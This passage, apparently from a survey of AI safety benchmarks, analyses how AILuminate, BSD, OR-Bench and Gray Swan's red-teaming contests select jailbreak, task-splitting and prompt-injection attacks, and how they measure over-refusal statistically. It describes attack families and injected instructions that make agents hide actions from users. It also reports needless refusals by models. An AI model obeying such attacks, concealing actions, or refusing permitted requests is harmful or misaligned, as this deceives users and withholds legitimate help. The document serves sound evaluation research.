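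The ranking in the third step removes the opposite kind of prompt, which many systems fail. The ideal prompt gets two unsafe responses and ten safe ones, so that most systems start with some safe behaviour that a jailbreak could break down. The discarded prompts matter for safety, but AILuminate's ordinary tests can already cover them. SSPBench's rule, which favours prompts that half the models fail, would have picked quite different seeds from the same pool.

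The ranking has no fixed cut-off, so seeds for different hazards can differ in difficulty even though they went through the same steps. If a hazard has at least 75 prompts with exactly two unsafe responses, all its candidates come from that group. Otherwise, prompts with three or more unsafe responses also become candidates.

Every seed had drawn unsafe responses from at least 2 of the 12 screening systems, or 16.7%. On the eight systems that the team later scored, the plain seeds drew unsafe responses 11.08% of the time. The drop was much larger for violent crime. Its 24 seeds must have drawn at least 48 unsafe responses out of 288 in the screen, but the reported rate of 1.56% on the scored systems corresponds to 3 out of 192.

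The scored systems may simply be safer than the screening ones. Luck probably played a part too, as it does when a builder keeps attacks that worked once. Suppose a hazard has 1,000 prompts, and each has a 5% chance of an unsafe verdict on each system. With 12 systems, about 118 prompts will get at least two unsafe verdicts. About 99 of those will get exactly two, enough to fill all 75 places. The prompts chosen from those 99 would have an unsafe rate of 16.7% in the screen, but an expected rate of only 5% on a fresh run.

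Two unsafe verdicts are therefore weak evidence that a prompt is hazardous, especially since the judge may have got some of them wrong. This problem should largely not affect the published baseline, because the team reran the seeds on the scored systems instead of reusing the screening results.

In the last step, the reviewers looked for prompts that had a clear harmful aim and were short, direct, grammatical and easy to transform. Short prompts are practical because the same attacks have to be applied to every seed, and long requests are hard to encode or reword consistently. But these criteria make the seeds more like AdvBench's one-line prompts and less like detailed requests such as HarmBench's contextual ones, on which attacks succeeded more often. The seeds are also public, so developers may have trained on them. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts secret and plans to take future seeds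 from the private set.

### Choosing the attacks and their settings

Version 0.7's classification determines which attacks the benchmark includes. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that well-known styles such as role-play tend to dominate informal collections. If the mix of attacks changes between releases, a system can seem to have become safer when only the test has changed.

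They searched research databases and practitioners' lists for attacks published between 2015 and 2025, and kept revising their scheme until every attack they had collected fitted exactly one class. The class depends on how a prompt manipulates the model, whatever harm it aims at. There are four families:

- Perturbations change the spelling or wording of a request.
- Encoding attacks put it into another form, such as unusual characters or a structured data format.
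- Overt carriers surround it with ordinary language, such as a role-play or an order to ignore the rules.
- Composition attacks build it from fragments or exploit the order of its parts.

These divide into eight categories and 17 specific mechanisms. Version 1.0 has 12 attacks, with at least one in every category, so it covers at most 12 of the 17 mechanisms. The team had to leave one attack out of the results because the judge couldn't assess it properly, which removed a whole category, "content framing and deception". This omission matters because the category would probably include the false claim to be in a hacking competition, which Google reported had worked on Gemini.

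The headline result depends heavily on the mix of attacks. On average, role-play and template attacks drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and wrappers and schemas, which put the request in a structured format, 32.8%. The rates for encoding tricks, direct orders to ignore the rules and both kinds of perturbation ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. The plain seeds drew unsafe responses 11.08% of the time, so a benchmark made only of role-play and template attacks would have shown a rise of about 25 percentage points, and one made only of the weakest category a rise of about 1 point.

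Goel and colleagues had already noticed in version 0.5 that when all attacks count equally, weak ones dilute the effect of strong ones. Equal weighting is reasonable for checking a system's defences across many methods, but it does not represent an attacker who can choose a method and would presumably choose role-play.

Many attacks also have several variants or settings. To choose among these, Maple and colleagues took about 15 other AILuminate prompts, roughly one per hazard, and disguised them using a range of documented settings. They tested the disguised prompts on three models, Gemma 2 9B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept the settings with the highest attack success rates.

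This is a second difficulty filter, and luck affects it less than it affects a filter that keeps individual prompts because they worked. The 15 prompts don't count towards the results, so a setting that did well on them by chance doesn't inflate the scores. The team also kept attack prompts that failed on the scored systems, and replaced only those in which the disguise was invalid or incomplete.

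The choice of settings is still noisy. If each setting was tested with one response per prompt and model, it had 45 responses in total, so a 40% success rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The team may often have picked the second- or third-best setting, in which case the published rates slightly understate how often these attacks can succeed.

### A model that helped to build its own test

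Some attacks query a model repeatedly to find wording that works on it, so scoring that model alongside the others would be unfair. MLCommons therefore does not score any model that helped generate attacks or choose their settings, or any model that serves as a judge. This exclusion matters because models used to filter test items can fall in the rankings, as they did in the AFLite experiments.

The rule failed for one system. One attack used Qwen2.5-7B to write its prompts, and the team also scored a compressed version of that model under a slightly different name, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Turbo. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap only after running the tests, and kept both the model and the attack. They acknowledge that Qwen's result may look worse than it should.

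They also calculated how much the attack could matter. Let R be Qwen's unsafe rate across all 11 attacks, each with equal weight. In the worst case, the affected attack succeeded every time. The other ten then average (11R − 1)/10, so removing the affected attack lowers the rate by

R − (11R − 1)/10 = (1 − R)/10

If R were 30%, for example, it could fall by at most 7 points. The team says removing the attack wouldn't change Qwen's grade on the five-grade scale from Poor to Excellent.

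This limit applies only to the attack that Qwen wrote. The calculation doesn't account for Qwen also being one of the three models used to choose the settings, which could have made other attacks unusually effective against it. The average covers only three small systems, so any error in Qwen's result has a large effect on it.

The rule excludes specific models but not their relatives. Gemma 2 and DeepSeek-R1 were used to choose the settings, and the scored systems include two newer Gemma models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two of these three, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did better under attack than without it, so there is no sign of a large penalty for them. The stated rule also doesn't cover the 12 systems that screened the seeds. Before any tests run, version 1.1 will check the candidates against a list of attack-generating and judging models.

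### The Resilience Gap

Each scored system receives every seed in plain form and again in disguise. The judge counts a response as unsafe if it treats the harmful act as acceptable or gives practical help with it. The Resilience Gap, which Goel and colleagues introduced, is

Resilience Gap = safe rate on plain seeds − safe rate on attack prompts

In version 1.0, attacks raised the unsafe rate from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The gap is a net figure because attacks can turn safe responses into unsafe ones but can also turn unsafe responses into safe ones, for instance by confusing the model. A gap of zero therefore doesn't mean that the attacks changed nothing.

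These are the unsafe rates for each hazard, in percent, from the lowest baseline to the highest:

| Hazard | Plain | Attacked | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21 | 14.78 | 9.57 |
| Sex-related crimes | 7.29 | 16.87 | 9.58 |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85 | 20.45 | 11.59 |
| Defamation | 11.46 | 19.74 | 8.29 |
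| Intellectual property | 14.06 | 22.66 | 8.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06 | 16.05 | 1.99 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71 | 20.60 | 2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |

Maple and colleagues suggest that an attack has the most refusals to overcome in the hazards that systems refuse most often. They also point out that hazards with a high baseline have less room to get worse. The correlation between baseline and gap is about −0.9, partly because the gap is calculated by subtracting the baseline. Under attack, the scores for all 11 hazards are within eight points of each other, so their gaps differ mostly because of the scores on the plain seeds, the part of the test that the screen affects most directly.

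The gap also varies widely between systems. The three small ones had an average gap of about 21 points. Three of the five large ones, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points. If each system counts equally, the large ones must average about −0.5 points, so the small ones account for the entire overall gap.

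The team calls the difference between small and large systems preliminary, and it depends on the size cutoff. Gemma 4 31B is at the cutoff of 31 billion parameters and counts as large. If it had counted as small, the small systems' average would have been about 16 points or less.

The overall gap was much larger in version 0.5, at 19.8 points, and none of the 39 text systems tested scored better under attack. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as progress, because the systems, seeds, attacks and judge all changed between the two versions.

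They offer three explanations for the negative gaps. The system may fail to understand the disguised request, the judge may fail to understand the disguised response, or the system may recognise the jailbreak and refuse. Their results can't show which is right. Failure to understand seems less likely for models as capable as Kimi K2.6 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at least with simple disguises. The gaps could also be due to chance. Each system's baseline comes from 264 responses, and at a rate of 11% the standard error is about 2 points, so a gap of a few points in either direction may mean little.

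A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would score well on this benchmark, even if it also refused harmless requests in the same format. The team may test separately whether a model refuses because of the disguise or because of the harm. One way to test this would be to apply the same attacks to harmless requests.

### What the pairing cancels out

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities behind the rates must be comparable, and the rates must measure those quantities validly. As an analogy, they describe a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. No sample would be large enough to make that comparison fair.

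Pairing largely meets the first condition. The plain and disguised prompts have the same harmful aims, in the same proportions, and each system answers both under the same settings, so a system's ordinary failures don't count as successes for the jailbreak. Each seed has one plain version and up to 11 disguised ones. The extra tries don't inflate the result, because the benchmark averages the disguised results instead of counting a seed as broken if any disguised version works.

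Judge error is harder to cancel out. The team checked the judge against 859 human-labelled responses. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses. It also wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, partly because the team had tuned it to let few unsafe responses through. Nine people labelled the first 40 responses and agreed closely, but only one person labelled each of the rest.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If the judge flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, the reported unsafe rates could not be as low as 11% or 19%. The labelled responses were probably harder to assess than typical responses, many of which may be plain refusals. Nobody can therefore use the published error rates to correct the results.

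If the judge made each kind of error at the same rate on plain and attacked prompts, the measured gap would be smaller than the true one but in the same direction. But Maple and colleagues find that responses to attacks are harder to judge, which is a more serious problem. Suppose that 10% of responses are truly unsafe with or without an attack, and the judge catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the safe responses to plain prompts and 10% of the safe responses to attacks, the measured rates are 10.9% and 19%. The gap of 8.1 points is slightly more than the benchmark's 7.57, even though the attacks had no effect. The true gap could also be larger than the measured one if the judge misses harmful content inside encoded responses. MLCommons accepts that its unsafe rates are not precise estimates, and is withholding each system's results by hazard until it can publish them with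 margins of error.

Pairing also can't correct for the seed screen, because both rates cover only the seeds that passed it. Suppose a hazard has 1,000 prompts. Without attacks, systems never fail on 800 of them, fail 12% of the time on another 150, and fail 80% of the time on the last 50, where attacks make no difference. The screen keeps only prompts from the group of 150, where attacks raise the unsafe rate from 12% to 20%, so the benchmark reports a gap of 8 points. It would report the same 8 points whether attacks succeed 15% of the time on the group of 800, which makes the gap across all 1,000 prompts 13.2 points, or only 3% of the time, which makes it 3.6.

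Some evidence suggests that the screen makes the gap too small. The hazards with the fewest failures on plain prompts had the largest gaps, and Golchin and Wetter's rewrites worked on most of the AdvBench requests that models refuse in plain form. But a request that all 12 systems recognise as harmful may also be easier to recognise in disguise, particularly under the weaker attacks in this benchmark.

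The screen also affects the negative gaps. A system that refuses every plain seed can't do better under attack, so its gap can't fall below zero. By requiring two unsafe responses, the team chose seeds that some systems answer harmfully, and a jailbreak can turn those harmful answers into refusals.

As with other filtered tests, the team could fix this by running a random sample of the discarded prompts and reweighting. This would take fairly little extra work because the team has already run the whole practice set, but the eight systems would have to answer each sampled prompt both plain and disguised.

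## BSD and OR-Bench: keeping only what safeguards refuse

The MLCommons screen favoured requests that most systems already handled safely. Two other benchmarks go further and include only requests that were refused. Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) treats a refusal as evidence that a question is harmful, while OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals, treats it as evidence that a model has made a mistake.

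### Why split-up misuse needs hard questions that models refuse

BSD covers attackers who split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, assume that such an attacker has a weak model without safeguards, running on their own computer, and access to a strong commercial model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks the task into innocent-looking questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. A "stateful" defence is meant to detect this by checking a user's earlier requests as well as the current one.

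The researchers want to know how much the strong model helps, which they call misuse uplift:

uplift = success rate with the attack − success rate of the weak model alone

The questions have to be too hard for the weak model and refused by the strong one. If the weak model can do the task by itself, there is almost no uplift to measure. If the strong model answers when asked directly, the attacker has no reason to split the task up.

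Existing sets failed one of the two requirements. HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime requests were too easy, since most of the weak models scored above 80% on them after a simple jailbreak. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered, without refusing, more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a multiple-choice set about knowledge relevant to weapons and hacking.

### From 4,800 questions to 50

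Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's biology questions to make them more harmful, which it did without objecting. They then applied three filters to about 4,800 candidates:

1. Three strong models that would answer such questions (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) had to choose the same option. This left 4,042.
2. A safety-trained model, Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, had to refuse the question. This left 1,227.
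3. Two weaker open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral 8x22B, had to get it wrong in at least four of five runs. This left 50.

An appendix gives a larger starting pool of 7,500, in three rounds. Of these, 57 remained, and seven of those were then dropped as too similar. With either starting pool, about 1% remained. The same process produced 15 cybersecurity questions. The researchers share the questions only under controlled access.

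The last filter removed 96% of the questions that reached it. A question passed if the weak models got it wrong at least four times in five. If they had been guessing among four options, about 63% of the questions would have passed. So the weak models could answer most of the questions Claude refused, or could work out the answers from the options. Which questions count as "too hard" depends on the weak model. When the team used a much smaller one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the pipeline produced 126 easier questions.

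To check difficulty, the researchers tested ten models that seldom refuse. Scores on BSD had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a general measure of biology ability based on other tests, compared with 0.11 for WMDP's biology questions. The filters explain some of BSD's high correlation, since they keep questions that strong models answer and weak models miss. The check would be most convincing if none of the ten models were used as filters or closely related to those that were.

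### Agreement as a substitute for an answer key

The new questions had no answer key, so the researchers treated agreement among the strong models as a sign that the answer was right. This works well if the models make different mistakes. Suppose three models are each wrong on 20% of questions, independently, and pick at random among three wrong options. They will all choose the same wrong option on about 0.1% of questions. But if they all miss the same 10% of questions and choose the same wrong option on half of those, they will agree on a wrong answer for 5% of questions.

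Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies, which is a problem for a method that relies on strong models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models in that study scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Requiring unanimity is stricter than requiring a majority, but it doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake.

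The difficulty filter can make this worse. If the agreed answer were wrong for 2% of the 1,227 refused questions (about 25), and the weak models chose another option on ten of those, the filter would keep the ten as "hard". They would then make up a fifth of the final 50 questions. An expert could check all 50.

The agreement filter also removed about 760 questions on which the three strong models disagreed. Some were probably badly written, but others may have been questions that only one of the models could answer. Those matter a lot for misuse, because an attacker would most want to use the model that can answer them.

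### What Claude's refusals left out

The refusal filter removed 2,815 questions that Claude did not refuse. Many were presumably harmless, even though GPT-4.1 was meant to make every question harmful, but some may well have been dangerous questions that Claude should have refused. The filter discards both, so BSD leaves out the simplest form of misuse, in which someone asks a strong model a harmful question and gets an answer.

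It also ties the test to where Claude draws the line. These are the shares of the 50 biology questions answered correctly, in percent, with a refusal counting as wrong. The third column shows the best of four jailbreak methods, and the last shows the researchers' improved way of splitting questions:

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
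| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |

Claude's low scores in the first column result from the filter, so they can't be used to compare it with the other models. GPT-5's 1.3% is more informative because GPT-5 was not used to filter the questions. o3-mini answered most of the questions when asked directly, so splitting them up gained the attacker very little. BSD tests covert misuse only for models that refuse roughly what Claude refused.

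Every attack was limited to 12 calls to the strong model per question, so none had the advantage of extra tries, a problem in many comparisons. With only 50 questions, though, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so most of the differences between the last two columns are too small to mean much. The exception is GPT-5, where splitting did far better than any jailbreak. Part of that gap arises because a refused jailbreak scores zero, while a split question always gets an answer from the weak model, even if it has to guess. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it did every step itself, so GPT-5's help added about 20 points.

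Split requests were also harder to detect. The researchers scored detection as the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that screens prompts, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on split requests. Training it on examples raised the scores to 0.89 and 0.76. A stateful defence, which keeps each user's most suspicious requests and judges them together, reached 0.86 with a larger model. But when the researchers mixed in harmless requests and set the defence to catch 90% of attackers, fewer than one in five of the users it flagged were attackers.

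Claude's refusals affect these figures too. A request counted as harmful if it came from a BSD question and harmless if it came from a WMDP question, so the classifiers had to predict whether Claude had refused the original question.

The stateful defence also assumes that the company can link all of an attacker's requests to one account. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that, without that link, all ten defences they tested either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many harmless requests.

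### Making harmless prompts out of harmful ones

A model that refused everything would look very safe on most of the benchmarks described so far. Tests of needless refusal, or over-refusal, are meant to catch this. In XSTest, an older test, researchers wrote the safe prompts by hand, which kept the set small. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found in *OR-Bench* that newer models could answer nearly all of them.

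OR-Bench automated the writing of its prompts. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safeguards, wrote 2,000 harmful seeds in each of ten categories, then rewrote each seed as five prompts meant to look suspicious but be harmless. In one worked example, a request for help breaking into a house becomes a request from someone who has lost their keys and needs to get into their own home. The researchers told the model not to use fictional settings or reassuring words like "legal", because its early attempts had relied on them.

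Some rewrites were still harmful, so a panel of GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro voted on every rewrite. Prompts that a majority rated safe went into the benchmark. Mistral 7B, which the researchers describe as having no safety moderation, then answered the remaining prompts, and those whose answers the panel rated safe went in too. About 80,000 prompts passed. The benchmark also has 600 harmful prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

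The researchers considered Claude 3 Opus for the panel but dropped it because it agreed with Llama 3 on only 56% of prompts and with Gemini on 53%. GPT-4 agreed with each of those two on more than 80%. Claude was also one of the models that refused most on OR-Bench. Claude may have been too cautious, but a panel that excludes the strictest judge is bound to classify that judge's refusals as unnecessary.

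To check the panel, Cui and colleagues compared it with one author and three paid workers on 100 prompts, treating the majority of all five labels as the correct answer. The panel matched the majority on 93% of prompts, the author on 94%, and the workers on 71% to 78%. However, the panel's own label counted toward that majority. The workers agreed with one another only 43% of the time, which suggests that many prompts have no obvious answer.

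### The hard subset

Newer models refused few of the 80,000 prompts, so the researchers made a hard subset of 1,319. A prompt qualified if at least three models from a second panel refused it. This panel consisted of large models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Opus, Qwen 1.5 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are some of the refusal rates, in percent:

| Model | On the second panel | Full set | Hard subset |
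|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (first version) | No | 34.7 | 57.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No | 20.9 | 96.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 16.5 | 87.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0 | 91.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | Yes | 5.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 2.2 | 37.7 |
| Mistral Large | No | 1.4 | 9.7 |

Claude 3 Opus refused nearly all of the hard subset (last column) but only 9% of the full set. Cui and colleagues say that the hard subset amplifies refusal rates and that the full set is a better guide to normal use. Even the full set is far from ordinary use, since every prompt in it began as a harmful one.

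The hard subset also changes the models' ranking. The first GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost four times as many prompts as Claude 3 Opus on the full set, but far fewer on the hard subset. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Qwen 1.5 72B refused about equally often on the full set, but on the hard subset Qwen, which was on the panel, refused nearly five times as many prompts as Gemini. Llama 2 70B refused less often than its smaller relative on the full set but more often on the hard subset, which the researchers think may be due to how they built the subset. Claude 3 Haiku was not on the panel and still refused 96% of the hard prompts, so the filter can also worsen the scores of models related to the panel's members.

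Requiring three refusals also hides weaknesses that only one model has. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 53.6% of the full set's harmless prompts about sex, by far its worst category. In the hard subset it refused 15.1% of them. Few other models shared the problem, so most of the prompts that would have revealed it didn't qualify. (The researchers detected refusals by keywords on the full set and with GPT-4 on the hard subset, but the two methods differed by less than 6 points in their checks, which is far too little to explain this.)

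### Are the hard prompts really harmless?

Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their first panel are harmful. That is a small error in the full set of 80,000, but the harmful share is larger in the hard subset, which is drawn from prompts that at least three models refuse. Suppose 1,440 of the 80,000 are harmful, and at least three models refuse 80% of these but only 3% of the harmless ones. Then about 1,150 harmful prompts and 2,360 harmless ones would qualify, and about a third of the refusals counted as needless would be correct.

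Estimates of how many hard prompts are actually harmful differ widely. Two experts working for Cui and colleagues flagged 38 of the 1,319 prompts, or 2.9%. *ORFuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had 20 volunteers review a tenth of the hard subset, and the majority judged about 51% of those prompts harmful. The volunteers were close to evenly split on 32% of the prompts, and their overall agreement was moderate (0.552, where 1 is perfect).

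The two groups were probably answering different questions. Cui and colleagues count a refusal as needless whenever a safe and helpful answer is possible, even if the asker may have bad motives. The volunteers judged whether the request itself was toxic. Almost all of them objected to a prompt about voicing controversial opinions online "while avoiding detection", although a model could answer it with ordinary privacy advice. Neither standard is obviously wrong, but the choice between them affects the scores a lot. Llama 3.1 8B refused roughly 58% of the volunteers' sample, but only about 27% of the prompts they considered harmless.

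Another weak point is that rejected prompts get a second chance based on Mistral's answers. *DDOR* (2026), which describes a rival method, objects that the final label may reflect how Mistral behaves and not what the prompt asks for. If Mistral refuses a harmful prompt, the panel is judging a safe answer and may let the prompt in. This could happen, since Mistral does have some safeguards. By the volunteers' verdicts, the same version refused more than half of a sample of OR-Bench's harmful prompts.

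*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) examined how Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B represent OR-Bench prompts internally. The full set lies close to harmless requests, and the hard subset lies closer to harmful ones. The hard prompts may actually be harmful, or the models may misclassify them as harmful and so refuse them. Some later users have filtered the prompts manually to address this uncertainty. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, used the 962 prompts that remained after its filtering.

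Doubtful prompts also weaken one of OR-Bench's main findings. Across 32 models, refusal rates on the hard and harmful prompts had a rank correlation of 0.89, which Cui and colleagues read as a trade-off between safety and helpfulness. If many of the hard prompts are borderline, some of that correlation is inevitable. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and harmful answers. Qwen2.5 7B did well on both, while Airavata, an Indian model, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts and still gave harmful answers to 11.7% of the harmful ones. But the filter can't fully explain the 0.89, because Deniz and colleagues found a correlation of 0.84 on freshly generated prompts. The choice of models probably affects the correlation too.

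### When the boundary moves

Both benchmarks reflect which prompts particular models refused when the builders ran their filters, and developers keep changing what their models refuse. The Llama 2 models refused about 91% of OR-Bench's hard prompts on average and the Llama 3 models about 54%, but Llama 3.1 70B refused only 3%. Claude's refusal rate fell from 91% with Claude 3 Opus to 44% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Gemini's rose from 10% to 88% between versions 1.0 and 1.5 Pro.

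A falling refusal rate is not always an improvement. Llama 3.1 70B also answered 30% of OR-Bench's harmful prompts, while Llama 2 70B answered 0.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 3%, about the same as Claude 3 Opus. A developer needs to test on both the harmless and the harmful prompts to tell whether a model has improved or just refuses less.

By August 2026, current models rarely failed the older tests of needless refusal. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on ten public prompt sets. The models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in XSTest, an older set, but 15% to 45% of those in FalseReject, a newer one. Jordan counted only refusals that the model wrote, and recorded blocks by a company's separate classifier as a different outcome. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test on biological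 research prompts, counts both as refusals. The two are equally unhelpful to a user, but a company can change its classifier overnight without changing the model, which would make a benchmark built on the classifier's refusals outdated.

The usual response is to build a harder set. Zhang and colleagues used a program that repeatedly rewrote prompts to find ones that models refuse, while a judge model trained on the volunteers' labels checked that the prompts were harmless. Ten models refused the resulting 1,855 prompts 64% of the time on average. The judge improves on OR-Bench's panel, but the new set still consists of prompts that some models refused in 2025. Different tests of needless refusal also don't agree with one another. Deniz and colleagues found that XSTest had a weak negative correlation with their own new test (−0.16), while OKTest, another older set, had a moderate positive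 one (0.38).

BSD's questions are meant to be too hard for weak models, but models that anyone can download now answer most of the biology questions. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-72B, a larger relative of one of the filter models, answered 68% of them, and Qwen3-235B answered 73%. Splitting the questions up and sending the parts to GPT-5 added 10 points to Qwen2.5-72B's score and nothing to Qwen3-235B's. An attacker with Qwen3-235B might still gain a lot from GPT-5 on harder questions, including some that the agreement filter removed.

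## Public contests: keeping the attacks that worked

Models wrote most of the items in BSD and OR-Bench. Contest organizers instead offer prize money, let anyone try to break a set of AI systems, and keep the attacks that work as test items. Players who get a refusal change the wording and try again, as the ANLI writers did, so a contest selects for difficult attacks while people are still writing them.

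The main example is a contest that the AI security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes it as the largest public contest of its kind up to then.

### How the 2025 contest worked

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an AI agent, simulated tools, rules for the agent and a harmful goal for the player. In one, the agent is a medical clerk that may open only the current user's records, and the player has to make it reveal another patient's. In another, the player has to get a sales agent to charge $350 for a vial of insulin when the legal limit is $35.

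The contest covered two threat models. In a direct attack, the player is the user. An indirect attack, usually called indirect prompt injection, relies on instructions planted in a place such as a log file.

Players attacked 22 models without knowing which was which. AI judges gave quick verdicts, and players could appeal to human experts. The prize pool of $171,800 rewarded the number of successful attacks, speed, and being the first to break a model.

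Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper also reports success rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, but these are per session, and a session can include many attempts. Players also chose what to attack and how, so the gap between the two rates doesn't come from a controlled comparison.

### From 62,000 successes to 4,700 tests

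Gray Swan built its Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark from the attacks that succeeded. A stricter AI judge checked these attacks again, and the researchers then sampled up to five for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 4,700.

With 22 models and 44 scenarios, this rule could produce at most 4,840 attacks. Nearly every combination of model and scenario must therefore have filled its quota, so a model that players broke thousands of times has about the same weight as one they broke rarely.

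The researchers ran ART on 19 models, including two that were not in the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most did so in close to 100% with ten. These figures are far above 3.4% largely because every attack in ART had already worked on some model.

Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to beat the weaker ones, and related models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. The paper shows most of this as a heatmap, but in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the contest, Zou says that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred to other models. One template, which players could reuse just by swapping in a new harmful task, worked against Gemini 1.5 Flash in 58% of scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B in 33%.

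### Weak models supply more of the attacks

A second Gray Swan contest tested only planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 players attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a marketing email contains an instruction to mark an important message as read and omit it from the assistant's summary. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and an AI judge checked that its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

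The players made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The researchers sampled up to nine successes for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 2,679 attacks.

This time the quota reduced the imbalance between source models but didn't remove it. Players made about 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, and 8.5% of them (roughly 1,670) worked. They made about 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest, and 0.5% (roughly 60) worked. In the final set, 344 attacks came from attempts on Gemini and only 44 from attempts on Opus.

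That matters because attacks that break strong models are much more powerful. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the 276 that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. A strong model's score therefore depends mostly on attacks that were unlikely to work on it. If a new model fails on 60% of the attacks that had broken Opus and 5% of the rest, its failure rate on the whole set is 5.9%, but it would be 9.2% if each of the 13 source models had equal weight.

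The models that supplied the attacks are also at a disadvantage. When the researchers reran the whole set, Opus failed on 2.5% of it, or about 67 attacks. At least half of its own 44 attacks worked on it again, so about a third or more of its failures came from attacks chosen because they had already beaten it. Without those 44, its failure rate would be at most about 1.7%. (The other half or less may have been lucky successes, since the contest ran each attack only once.)

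The models' ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easily the weakest in the contest, but on the selected attacks it failed 45% of the time, less often than Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%).

### What players have reason to find

A prize for the number of successful attacks encourages players to reuse whatever works. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks, all from one player, that worked on nine models in 21 scenarios. The player presented the agent's situation as a simulation with a fake control panel. The researchers had removed only exact copies aimed at the same model and scenario, so variations like these could stay. The 50 most active players accounted for about 88% of all activity, so the attacks largely reflect their habits.

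The players had advantages that few real attackers have. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single planted message, rather than an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

Safeguards around the models can also distort a contest. If a separate classifier blocks an attack, the player sees a failure and the benchmark leaves the attack out, even if it would have worked on the model itself. The 2026 contest's organisers partly avoided this by asking vendors to switch off their usual filters.

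But this means the players had no reason to learn to get past those filters. A product with its filters on may block many of the resulting attacks, and so look safer than it would against people who had practised on the full product.

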